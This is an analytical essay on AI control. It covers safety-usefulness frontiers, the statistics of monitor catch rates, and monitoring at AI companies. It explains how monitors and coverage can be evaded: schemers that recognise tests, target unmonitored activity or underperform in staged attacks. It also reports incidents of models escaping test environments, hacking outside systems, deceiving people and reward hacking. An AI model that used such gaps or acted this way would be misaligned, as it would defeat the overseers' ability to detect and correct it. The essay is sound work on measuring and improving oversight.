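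The target and the weights rank the options differently because an option that narrowly misses a target still fails it. B with light checks misses 91 by one point, which would barely change its weighted score. A developer could meet the target on average by choosing at random, with an 80% chance of B with light checks and a 20% chance of A with heavy checks. The average scores would be 82 for usefulness and 91 for safety, which beats the new option. But if every deployment has to reach 91, this doesn't work, because the safety score would be 90 four times out of five.

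### A frontier for an AI of unknown alignment

In *Friend or Foe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Annie Liang of Northwestern University derive a frontier of this kind mathematically. They consider a hospital that uses an AI to decide which patients receive a risky treatment. The hospital knows what share of patients in each age group would benefit, but not which individuals. The AI can identify those individuals from further data, and its goal is either the same as the hospital's or exactly the opposite.

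Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. For each policy, the paper calculates a best case, in which the AI is aligned and the data are as helpful as they could be, and a worst case, in which the AI is misaligned and the data let it do as much harm as possible. The frontier consists of the policies that no other policy dominates.

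The hospital has two safeguards. It can fix the share of patients treated in each group, leaving the AI to choose only which ones. It can also choose what data to give the AI, to limit how much it can learn about any patient's chance of benefiting.

An example from an earlier version of the paper shows why the first safeguard helps. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) imagine that 40% of patients need treatment and some attribute divides them into groups of 40% and 60%. Everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned AI reports that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the overall rate the hospital already knows. The hospital treats the whole larger group and scores −0.6. If it had fixed the treatment rate at 40%, the worst possible score would have been −0.4.

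If the hospital fixes the treatment rate but puts no limit on how informative the data can be, the frontier is a straight line on which any gain in the best case lowers the worst case by the same amount. In a group where 40% would benefit from treatment, the hospital scores 0 in both cases if it ignores the AI and treats nobody. If it lets the AI choose 40% of the patients to treat, it scores 0.4 at best and −0.4 at worst. If the AI chooses 20%, the scores are 0.2 and −0.2.

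Safety and usefulness change smoothly along a straight frontier, but a partial policy is never strictly better than both extremes. A hospital that gives the worst case more than half the weight should ignore the AI completely, and one that gives it less than half should rely on it fully.

The hospital can do better by limiting the data. Suppose it gives the AI only data under which every patient in this group has at least a 25% chance of benefiting, and lets it choose 20% of them for treatment. An aligned AI can still pick patients who are certain to benefit, for a score of 0.2. The worst a misaligned AI can do is pick patients with a 25% chance, for a score of −0.1. With unrestricted data and the same treatment rate, the worst score was −0.2. The restriction halves the possible harm without lowering the best-case score, so this point lies outside the old frontier.

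Once the hospital can choose such limits, the frontier bends and the hospital no longer faces an all-or-nothing choice. As it puts more weight on the worst case, it first restricts the data for a group and later stops using the AI for that group. Fudenberg and Liang give an example with three age groups, along with formulas for the weights at which the policy should change.

| Age group | Share who benefit | Start restricting the data at | Stop relying on the AI at |
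|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 52% | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 40–75 | 70% | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The hospital relies on the AI longest for the youngest group, where about half the patients benefit from treatment. Knowing the average helps least there, because neither treating everyone nor treating nobody works well. For patients over 75, treating nobody is already nearly right, so the AI can improve decisions only slightly.

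The paper's best and worst cases resemble usefulness and safety in control research, but its weights are not probabilities of scheming. The worst case assumes that the data are as unfavourable as possible, which may be far from true even if the AI is misaligned. The model covers one decision, so the hospital cannot catch the AI, learn from a catch or deter it. The only possible harm in the model is treating the wrong patients. An AI that could escape might do damage far greater than the scale of its task, and setting a fixed treatment rate would not prevent that.

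### Whether developers use a better frontier

A better frontier gives a developer better options, but the developer still has to choose one of them. Researchers often assume that the developer trades efficiently, meaning it adopts whichever measures give the most safety relative to the usefulness lost.

Redwood Research describes two situations in which this is reasonable. In the first, a "rushed reasonable developer" agrees about values and risks with the person judging its safety but has to keep developing AI, for instance because it thinks a competitor catching up would be disastrous. In the second, the developer cares less about the risk but makes concessions up to some total loss of usefulness, perhaps because valued employees might quit. If those employees can choose the concessions, they will pick the ones that add the most safety within that limit. In this case, the usefulness axis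 instead measures value as the developer sees it, and the safety axis measures value as the employees see it.

Redwood's own objection to its model is that much of the pressure on developers may come from people with other beliefs and priorities. A company that wants to calm its staff will adopt whatever calms them most easily. An outside assessor has to concentrate on risks it can explain to its audience, and the company will work on those. A law may require particular safeguards that legislators chose years earlier, partly because inspectors could verify them. In each case, whether the company uses a technique depends only weakly on how much the technique improves safety.

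A company under this kind of pressure may end up below the frontier. In the example that introduced the frontier, checking a random tenth of a model's actions was both less safe and less useful than using a monitor. A regulator might still require the random checks, because it is easy to confirm that they took place. If the company did only those checks, inventing a better monitor would not make it safer.

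A legal limit on total risk would lead the company to trade safety against usefulness efficiently again, since it would look for the least burdensome way to stay below the limit. Redwood doubts that governments will adopt a limit that works. It expects that regulators who understood the size of the risks would demand much more drastic action, and that a company that officially met such a limit would have relied on an inaccurate risk assessment.

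Redwood still defends the frontier for some purposes. It thinks small groups like the ten worried employees described earlier may reduce the risk a good deal, and they need to know which techniques sacrifice the least usefulness. It also argues that outsiders can check control more reliably than they can check whether a model is aligned, so control may work better when a company is not very sincere. For measures that depend on outside pressure, it suggests asking how hard it would be to get a company to adopt them. That depends partly on the loss of usefulness, but also on how easy the demand is to understand and who supports it.

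Even a developer that trades safety against usefulness efficiently may not become safer when the frontier improves. For example, a developer that weights the two equally might use B with light checks, which scores 85 for usefulness and 90 for safety. If a new method scores 95 for usefulness and 89 for safety, the total rises from 175 to 184, so the developer switches and loses a point of safety. The developer is better off by its own standards, but anyone who gives safety more than ten times the weight of usefulness would prefer the old method.

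Economists call this risk compensation. The term originally described drivers who respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously, and *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to AI. In its basic model, a lab decides how much capability C to develop after others have done an amount S of safety work. Capability lowers the chance of survival, and safety work makes that chance fall more slowly. A simple formula with this property is

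P(survival) = e^(−C/S).

If humanity survives, the lab values the outcome at C + k, where k is how much better life without the AI would be than a catastrophe. The lab maximises this value multiplied by the chance of survival, so it chooses C = S − k, or no capability if S is smaller than k. With k = 1, the lab builds nothing when S is 1, and survival is certain. When S is 2, it chooses C = 1 and the chance of survival is 61%. When S is 4, it chooses C = 3 and the chance falls to 47%, so more safety work makes the lab better off but also makes a catastrophe more likely.

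This extreme result depends on the lab always having more to gain from extra capability. If the lab is already near the limit of what it can usefully build, further safety work mostly lowers the risk. Aviation shows both effects. Early improvements led to more crashes because people began to fly, and later ones made each flight much safer. One commenter on the post argues that AI labs currently hold back very little for safety, so they have little caution to give up. The author agrees that this is probably true now but thinks it could well change as AI systems become more dangerous.

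### Whether to measure time instead

In the 2026 essay *The Changing North Star of AI Control*, the pseudonymous control researcher reinthal worries that researchers are starting to improve safety-usefulness frontiers for their own sake, and argues that the goal should be to reduce the time a bad model has before people stop it. Even after a monitor flags an attack, a company may need weeks of investigation, escalation and legal review before it withdraws the model, and a better frontier does not shorten that delay.

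The essay draws a comparison with interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how a team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a model's internal activity into simple parts. The team measured progress with a frontier that plotted how accurately a tool reproduced the activity against how few parts it used. The scores improved, but nobody could answer the team's question, "What error do we need", or tell what the improvement was worth.

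A safety-usefulness frontier without a target similarly does not show how much safety is enough. But its axes are much closer to what people care about, because avoiding a catastrophe has value in itself, while accurately reproducing a model's internal activity does not.

Google DeepMind also recommends using a proxy if success on it would convince researchers that they had made progress towards their real goal. A better frontier meets this condition if the attacks used to measure it are about as strong as a real schemer's. In a later comment, reinthal argues that this comparison is becoming harder to make as AI systems help write the attacks, because people can no longer be sure why an attack works, and a scheming AI might write weak ones on purpose.

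Time to detection could not replace the frontier, because constant alarms would reduce it to almost nothing. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) reviews the mathematics of detecting a change in a stream of data. In its example, the average of a noisy signal rises slightly at step 500, and a standard method detects the rise about 500 steps later. Declaring a change before step 500 would remove the delay, but it would be a false alarm. Researchers therefore look for the shortest average delay at a given level of false alarms. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) describes the same trade-off for attacks on computer systems, where a lower alarm threshold shortens the delay but produces more false alarms.

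False alarms reduce usefulness, so a developer that measures time also needs the usefulness axis. The imaginary company described earlier has a monitor that flags 1,000 transcripts a week, almost all of them harmless. If the company withdrew its model at the first flag, the model would run for about ten minutes.

An average detection time also leaves out undetected attempts. One system might find half of all attempts within an hour and miss the rest, while another finds 95% of all attempts within ten hours. The first has the shorter average detection time, but most developers would prefer the second unless the harm is complete within a few hours.

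The calculator that accompanies reinthal's essay estimates how many attacks get through before the company withdraws the model, given the monitor's performance and the time until withdrawal. If a model makes 100 attempts a day, the monitor misses 10% of them and the company takes 20 days to withdraw the model, 200 attacks get through. Halving either the delay or the miss rate reduces that to 100.

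How much a shorter delay helps depends on the kind of harm. If a model sabotages research a little each day, every day saved prevents about the same amount of damage, so it makes sense to count every reduction in delay as an improvement. If the model can copy itself out of the company's computers in an hour, cutting the response time from three weeks to one does nothing to stop that attempt, while cutting it from two hours to 30 minutes could prevent the escape. In that case, the time the harm takes is a natural target for the response time.

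In principle, the safety axis already accounts for response time, because a timely response raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A test that records only whether the monitor flagged an attempt leaves response time out, so it has to be measured separately. reinthal came to describe it in much the same way, as another measure of success "linked to the safety-usefulness frontier".

Adding time as a third axis gives more information about the options but makes them harder to rank. On safety and usefulness alone, A with heavy checks dominated B with heavy checks. If A takes a week to stop a scheming model and B takes an hour, neither dominates. The developer would have to decide how much a faster response is worth before ruling out even B with heavy checks.

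## What controlled tests of monitors show

AI companies test their monitors by staging attempts at misbehavior and counting how many the monitors flag. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published information about how they review their internal agents' actions after the fact.

### One monitor, three results

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026, revised 10 April) assesses Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and research. One of the AI monitors that check the model's work is given only what the model writes, including its reasoning. Anthropic tested this monitor on several sets of staged misbehaviour, including these three.

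| Test set | Unit of counting | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately misaligned models | Conversation | 3 of 3 |
| Conversations selected for stealth | Conversation | 96% |
| Synthetic examples of misaligned reasoning | Single response | 72% |

Anthropic trained the three models in the first row, all variants of an older Claude model, to undermine the company. It did not explicitly train them to hide this, so they were probably easier to spot than a real schemer would be. The second row comes from SHADE-Arena, a test that gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete in secret. For the third row, Anthropic told a model to play a misaligned AI and collected single responses about high-stakes work such as coding and alignment research.

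Part of the gap between 96% and 72% may come from counting conversations rather than responses, because the monitor has several chances to flag a conversation but only one to flag a response. If it had a 72% chance of flagging each response, independently of the others, it would flag 98% of conversations containing three such responses.

The third set also includes some responses in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it, which are not strictly attempts. Anthropic found that the monitor sometimes missed these responses. Anthropic would like to catch them too, but a developer that only wanted to know how many harmful actions get through would leave them out and get a different rate for the same monitor.

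On tests that people designed to be adversarial, the share that Anthropic's monitors flagged ran from near zero to above 90%.

Because of these differences, a catch rate has to be stated together with the attempts it was measured on. A developer can raise the rate by improving the monitor or by choosing easier attempts. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen mentions a test in which an agent tried to sabotage changes to OpenAI's code. OpenAI's monitor achieved a perfect score, but OpenAI called the task "unrealistically easy for the monitor in many ways".

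All these figures count flags, so they are upper limits on the catch rate. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. However, the April update includes one small test of this, in which Anthropic inserted five staged transcripts into a day of ordinary activity and the automatic filters that sort one monitor's flags passed four of them on. Anthropic did not run a similar test for the monitor in the table, and it regularly changes the filters without measuring how many attempts the new ones discard.

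Anthropic also tested how well it can spot misbehaviour during training, using a set of reward hacks, which are ways for a model to score well without properly doing its task. Its monitoring detected about 90% of them often enough to treat them as severe. The 10 April revision clarified that this test covered one key component of the training monitoring, so the 90% does not describe the full system.

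### How many catches are enough

Catching three attempts out of three is weak evidence that a monitor is good, because a poor one could easily do the same. A monitor that catches 80% of attempts will catch three in a row 51% of the time, and one that catches only half will do so 12.5% of the time.

If a monitor's true catch rate is r, and each attempt is an independent draw from the same population, the chance of catching all n attempts is rⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of r that would have made a perfect score less than 5% likely. The lowest value that survives satisfies

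rⁿ = 0.05, so r = 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3, this gives r = 37%. A perfect score on three attempts is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 63%. (The confidence level describes the method, which produces a bound that is too optimistic at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that this particular monitor misses less than 63%.)

The same equation gives the number of catches in a row that a developer needs to support a particular catch rate:

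n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(r).

When the miss rate is small, this is roughly three divided by the miss rate. A single miss makes the test much longer, as the last column shows.

| Catch rate to show at 95% confidence | Attempts needed with no misses | Attempts needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

To be fairly sure of demonstrating a 99% catch rate with this test, a developer also needs a monitor that misses only about a tenth as many attempts as that rate allows. A monitor with a true catch rate of exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of catching 299 attempts in a row, while one with a catch rate of 99.9% has a 74% chance.

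Sample size matters for imperfect scores too. Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations the 96% is based on. If the monitor flagged 24 out of 25, its miss rate could be as high as 18% at the same level of confidence. With 96 out of 100, the limit would be 9%, and with 960 out of 1,000, about 5%. In the test of the later filters, four out of five transcripts reached a reviewer, so the true share could be as low as 34%.

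Sample size is the easier problem, since AI models can write thousands of staged attempts cheaply. But the formula assumes that the attempts are independent, and thousands of variations on a few ideas are not. Suppose testers write 3,000 transcripts based on 15 strategies, and the monitor either catches every version of a strategy or misses every version. The test then contains only 15 independent trials. Even with a perfect score, the monitor could still miss 18% of strategies, whereas 3,000 independent catches would have supported a catch rate of 99.9%. Anthropic avoids this problem in part of its testing by counting strategies instead of transcripts.

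The formula also assumes that the staged attempts are representative of the attempts a real schemer would make. More testing does not fix this. Suppose testers have thought of the kinds of attack that make up 90% of a schemer's attempts, and the monitor catches all of those but only half of the rest. Its true catch rate is 95%. If the testers staged a million attempts of the known kinds, the monitor would catch them all, and the formula would give a lower bound above 99.999%.

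### Lessons from software reliability

Engineers faced a similar problem when they began to use software to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. A monitor resembles a reactor's emergency shutdown system, which has to act only when something else has gone wrong. Engineers rate such systems by their probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to a miss rate.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence engineers can gain from watching software run without failing. They looked at requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If an observer starts with no useful beliefs about the failure rate, and the software then runs without failure for a time t₀, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

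t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. The observer would have to watch the software run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to expect an even chance of another billion.

Suppose an observer initially considers every catch rate from 0% to 100% equally likely for a monitor. After n catches and no misses, the chance that the monitor catches the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to the track record of a software development method. After three catches out of three, that chance is 80%. The chance that the monitor catches all of the next n attempts is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is slightly more than half. So even after 299 catches in a row, the observer should expect about an even chance of at least one miss in the next 299 attempts.

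An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more confident, but that confidence comes mostly from the earlier belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want a median time to failure of a million hours but are willing to test for only 1,000. They essentially have to believe the system meets that target before they start testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a good development process, mathematical proofs or experience with similar products could justify such a belief, and concluded that these helped only modestly.

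Improving a system by finding and fixing its faults also gets harder over time. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures less often and are harder to find. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, from 289 to 1,054, while total testing time rose by a factor of almost 12. Developers who patch a monitor after each miss can expect something similar, because they will tend to fix the blind spots that staged attempts hit most often first.

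Each patch also weakens the earlier evidence, since it may create a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can only be confident in a fix after the software has run for a long time without a failure caused by that fix. A monitor that caught 299 attempts last month and has since received new instructions is, strictly speaking, a different monitor. A developer can rerun the old attempts to check that nothing has obviously broken, but if the developer used those attempts to write the new instructions, a perfect score is weak evidence that the monitor will catch attempts it has not seen.

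Adding a second monitor would avoid the long tests if the two monitors' misses were independent. If each missed 10% of attempts, only 1% would get past both, and testers can establish a 10% miss rate with a few dozen attempts. This calculation proved too optimistic in experiments with software that separate teams had written for the same purpose. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others.

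For instance, suppose a fifth of all attempts are hard to catch, and each monitor misses 42% of the hard ones and 2% of the others, or 10% overall. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, 3.6% of all attempts will get past both monitors, over three times the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Anthropic's two main monitors both run on Claude Opus 4.6, so they may well share more weaknesses than programs by separate teams. To find out how often the monitors fail together, testers have to run both on the same attempts, and confirming a very low joint miss rate again takes a very large test.

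Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They found that standard statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing for life-critical software, and that modelling the gradual removal of faults did not avoid this problem.

These arguments apply only to claims of extremely high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that engineers who follow a standard when they could have measured reliability may miss chances to reduce risk. Catch rates of 90% or 99% are well within what testers can measure for a fixed population of attempts. A developer that needs far higher reliability would do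 better to design the wider system so that no single piece of software has to be that reliable, as Littlewood and Strigini also suggest. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, assessors were never to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

### When a model can tell tests from use

Unlike a software fault, a scheming AI might stay hidden until testing ends. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple mathematical model to show how much difference this makes. The model covers tests of the AI itself, in which the developer gives it chances to misbehave and sees whether it takes them.

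In their example, a company has built a coding assistant and thinks there is a 50% chance it is misaligned. It runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times, but only if it finds no deliberate vulnerability in the results. An aligned assistant always writes secure code. The company recognises every vulnerability it sees during the tests.

In the simplest version, a misaligned assistant inserts a vulnerability in 1% of tasks, chosen at random. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. An aligned assistant would certainly pass. By Bayes' rule, a perfect score cuts the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 to 20,000.

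This impressive result depends heavily on the 1%. The next table keeps everything else the same and varies how often a misaligned assistant misbehaves.

| Share of tasks with a vulnerability | Chance of passing all tests | Chance of misalignment after passing | Vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses, if misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 48% | 1 |

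A strategic assistant would choose its own rate. Suppose it cannot tell tests from use, values each vulnerability in use equally and gets nothing from secure code or from failing the tests. If it misbehaves with probability p on every task, it will want to maximise

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

The first factor is the assistant's chance of passing, and the second is the number of vulnerabilities it can expect to insert if it passes. A higher p lowers the first but raises the second. The assistant's best choice is p = 1/1,001, which gives it a 37% chance of passing and, if it passes, about ten expected vulnerabilities in use.

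The tests still help a great deal here. The company catches a misaligned assistant 63% of the time, and one that passes inserts about ten vulnerabilities when it could have inserted 10,000. Running more tests would reduce the damage further but would not catch more misaligned assistants. With 10,000 tests, the assistant would misbehave a tenth as often, so it would still have a 37% chance of passing, and if it passed it would insert only one vulnerability on average.

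The paper's general formula also implies a threshold like the one for deterrence. If the assistant values secure work in real use at more than 1/1,001 of the value of a vulnerability, its best choice is never to insert one. It will then pass every test, so the company learns nothing about the assistant's aims. The code is still secure as long as the assistant can't tell tests from real use.

A misaligned assistant that always knows when it is being tested can write secure code in all 1,000 tests and insert a vulnerability in every one of the 10,000 uses. An aligned assistant would also pass every test, so a perfect score does not change the odds of misalignment, however many tests are run.

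Partial knowledge can be nearly as bad. Kovařík and colleagues consider an assistant that occasionally sees a clue that could only appear in a test or only in real use. If clues to real use are common, the assistant can misbehave only when it is certain it is in real use and behave well otherwise, so the company will never catch it in a test. If clues to tests are common instead, the absence of a clue suggests real use, and the assistant may risk misbehaving. The company can then sometimes catch it, and more tests may help.

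This matters even if the company is unsure whether its assistant recognises tests. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that a misaligned assistant would recognise all of them. A misaligned assistant then has at least a 20% chance of passing, so a perfect score cannot reduce the chance of misalignment below about 17%. If the company lowers the 20% to 1%, the limit falls to about 1%. Beyond a certain number of tests, the company would learn more by making them harder to recognise than by running more.

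Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently, and understand their monitoring better, than researchers believe. A better understanding of the monitoring would make it harder to be confident that the models can't exploit gaps in it. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic nevertheless says that this only partly undermines its assessments of alignment. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that it undermines them much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The calculation above supports this objection, because Bayes' rule uses the probability that a misaligned model would pass, and a misaligned model has the strongest reason to behave differently in tests.

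Staged attempts avoid part of the problem because testers arrange the misbehaviour instead of waiting for the model to misbehave on its own. But a model often has to carry out the attempts, and it might hold back. Anthropic could not rule this out for Claude Mythos Preview in SHADE-Arena, since the model could probably recognise the tasks as tests. If it performed below its real ability, the monitor's score was too high.

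The monitor is also an AI model, so it too might behave better in a test. Anthropic looked for signs of this by giving copies of a model opportunities to overlook bad behaviour by another copy. Anthropic found nothing concerning but describes these tests as small and probably not very realistic.

Kovařík and colleagues warn against taking their model too literally. In the version where the assistant can't recognise tests, a company could apparently make the expected harm as small as it liked by running enough of them. But a real assistant might cause harm that the company can't distinguish from an honest mistake, or wait for a situation that couldn't be a test. The model is more useful for showing how different assumptions change the results than for its exact numbers.

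### Comparing monitors on the same attempts

Tests are on firmer ground when they compare two monitors. If the staged attempts are too easy, they are too easy for both, and the better monitor may still come out ahead. (A set on which both score 100% can't separate them, however.)

Anthropic has a second monitor, which reads both the instructions the model receives and what the model writes. During early use of Claude Mythos Preview, this monitor gave its verdict immediately. Anthropic later switched to a version that reasons first, and tested both versions on the same sets.

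| Test set | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena side tasks, with a model that reasons | 94% | 97% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 completed side tasks | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 transcripts scored three times each | 90% | 87% |

The clearest difference is on Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test that Anthropic considers closer to how its staff use the model. The earlier version flagged 48 of the 69 transcripts, and the later version flagged 64. In the case least favorable to the later version, it missed five that the earlier one flagged and flagged 21 that the earlier one missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in 400 tests. The later version is almost certainly better on this kind of attempt, though its true miss rate could be as high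 as 15%.

On MonitorBench Hard, the earlier version did better by only two flags out of 60. Chance could easily explain that gap, especially since the 60 results come from just 20 transcripts. Anthropic also used a very slightly different monitor for this set.

The later version marked 1% of ordinary activity as suspicious, compared with 0.3% for the earlier one, so some of its advantage may come from flagging more of everything. Testers could check this by adjusting both versions to flag the same share of ordinary activity and then comparing them again.

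Comparisons between monitors also depend on how the attacks were produced. Attacks that a red team develops by trying them repeatedly against one monitor will exploit that monitor's particular weaknesses, so a new monitor tested on them will look better than it is. Anthropic notes that outside testers in one exercise worked mostly against the earlier version, so the results probably favour the later one. A fairer test would give a red team the same time and help against each monitor, though the two monitors would then face different attacks.

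If one monitor catches a larger share of every kind of attempt than another, it will catch more attempts in total, whatever mixture a schemer makes. A higher average catch rate doesn't guarantee this, because a schemer that knows the monitor's weaknesses will make only the kind of attempt it is most likely to miss. Suppose the old monitor catches 90% of one kind of attempt and 60% of another, and the new one catches 99% of the first kind and still 60% of the second. In a test with equal numbers of each, the catch rate would rise from 75% to 79.5%, but a schemer that always chose the second kind would succeed just as often as before.

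To estimate an absolute catch rate for a real schemer from test results, a developer has to judge which attempts the schemer would make. Anthropic's "best guess" is that its monitoring flags a high share of most kinds of harmful transcript, that Claude Mythos Preview could not reliably exploit the weaknesses Anthropic knows about, and that the model would probably attack more than once if it attacked at all. If monitoring catches 72% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one catch to 92%.

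Anthropic supports this point by calculating what happens if a model attacks at random, at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. With many opportunities, such a model has a 37% chance of never attacking, a 37% chance of attacking once and a 26% chance of attacking more than once. Anthropic observes that "never or at least twice" is more likely than "exactly once", at 63% to 37%. But the relevant comparison leaves out the cases with no attack, and among the rest a single attack is more likely than repeated attacks, at 58% to 42%. Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to tune its rate so precisely, but a different rate could make repeated attacks either more or less likely. Of the cases with any attack, 69% would involve repeated attacks if the model attacked twice as often, and 23% if it attacked half as often.

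The April update rated the overall risk as very low. Anthropic has since raised its rating to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain about how its models behave.

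## What records of monitoring in AI companies show

Records of real use don't provide a catch rate, because they contain only the harmful actions that somebody noticed. A company that finds 12 harmful actions in a year may have found all of them or one in a thousand. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it could not yet confidently measure false negatives, the harmful actions its monitor misses, on open-ended traffic.

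Most incidents that companies do find also differ from the attempts that control researchers worry about. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Company records therefore mostly show how well monitors notice models that cut corners, and a scheming model would probably hide its actions more carefully.

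### Estimating what a monitor missed

Employee reports offer a partial check on a monitor's catch rate. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that its employees had independently reported, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases. For example, a model might take 100 harmful actions, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. If employees report 20 of the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, and the monitor flags all 50 obvious ones and 10 subtle ones, then the monitor has flagged 100% of what employees reported but only 60% of the harmful actions.

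Random checks of unflagged activity can help estimate how much monitoring misses without relying on what employees happen to notice. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology outlet, describes OpenAI's monitoring as a series of layers. The first uses classifiers that need little compute to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, and later layers use AI models to read and investigate transcripts. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the first layer doesn't flag, so each harmful action in that sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged activity. If the later layers confirmed 80 harmful actions among the flagged activity and found one more in the sample, the first layer would have missed about 20 harmful actions and flagged about 80% of the total.

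The estimate is very rough when harmful actions are rare. If the first layer missed 58 of them, a 5% sample would still include none about one time in 20. The estimate also leaves out harmful actions that the later layers fail to recognise.

A company can also search its old logs once it knows what to look for. After discovering that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. By the same calculation as for staged attempts, a search that misses about half of such incidents could still have found all four. The search also looked only for harm that involved the internet.

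Trends are easier to measure than totals because they can be measured without knowing what share of cases a monitor catches. As long as that share stays constant, a doubling in the number of cases caught per transcript means that the behaviour has become twice as common. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports such a trend. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from the isolated environments where their hacking skills were being tested and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later ran its monitors over logs from a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more common as the training went on.

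A falling trend would be harder to interpret, because the model might have learned to hide the behaviour. Changing the monitor can also create a trend by itself. For example, when Anthropic switched to a monitor that reasons before judging, the change more than tripled the share of ordinary activity flagged.

### Coverage

Coverage, the share of activity that the monitor sees, is one of the few measures that a company can calculate without knowing how many attempts it missed. The chance of catching an attempt is the coverage multiplied by the catch rate on that activity. With 80% coverage and a 90% catch rate, the company catches 72% of all attempts.

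Raising coverage to 90% would increase the overall catch rate to 81%. Raising the catch rate on monitored activity to 99% would increase the overall rate only to 79%, and even a perfect monitor could not exceed 80% without more coverage. Each extra percentage point of coverage adds 0.9 points to the overall rate in this example, which supports treating coverage as a matter of degree.

This multiplication assumes that a model is equally likely to make attempts in monitored and unmonitored activity. Anthropic made roughly this assumption in its April risk update. It acknowledged that a model with enough knowledge of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring, but thought Claude Mythos Preview was unlikely to exploit them unless it was given the details. It therefore judged that incomplete coverage was probably similar to a fixed reduction in the monitor's catch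 rate.

A more capable schemer might concentrate its attempts in the unmonitored 20% of activity. If it made half its attempts there, the developer would catch only 45% of all its attempts. If it made all of them there, the developer would catch none, and raising coverage from 80% to 95% would not help unless the extra coverage included the activity the model had chosen. The value of extra coverage therefore depends on how much the model knows about what is monitored.

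Coverage also depends on whether it is counted in steps or transcripts. A monitor that reads a random 25% of an agent's steps reads at least one step in 94% of ten-step transcripts. Anthropic samples some of its internal activity this way and notes that, because most transcripts contain many actions, the sample covers most of the activity from its most common agent tools. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a monitor that covers 94% of transcripts may have read only a quarter of the steps.

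*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, reports that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agents' activity they monitor. They have given figures or descriptions for parts of it. OpenAI said in March that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. According to Diario TI, outside testers from METR and Redwood Research later found that between May and July, about 10% of the traffic that should have been monitored from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may have gone unreviewed. If a monitor catches 90% of the attempts at misbehavior in the traffic it reviews, a fall in coverage from 99.9% to 90% would lower the overall catch rate from 90% to 81%. Of every 100 attempts, ten would go unreviewed and the monitor would miss nine of the rest.

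More recent descriptions are broader but less exact. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. With a 90% catch rate on monitored activity, the overall catch rate would be 46% if "most" meant 51% of activity and 89% if it meant 99%.

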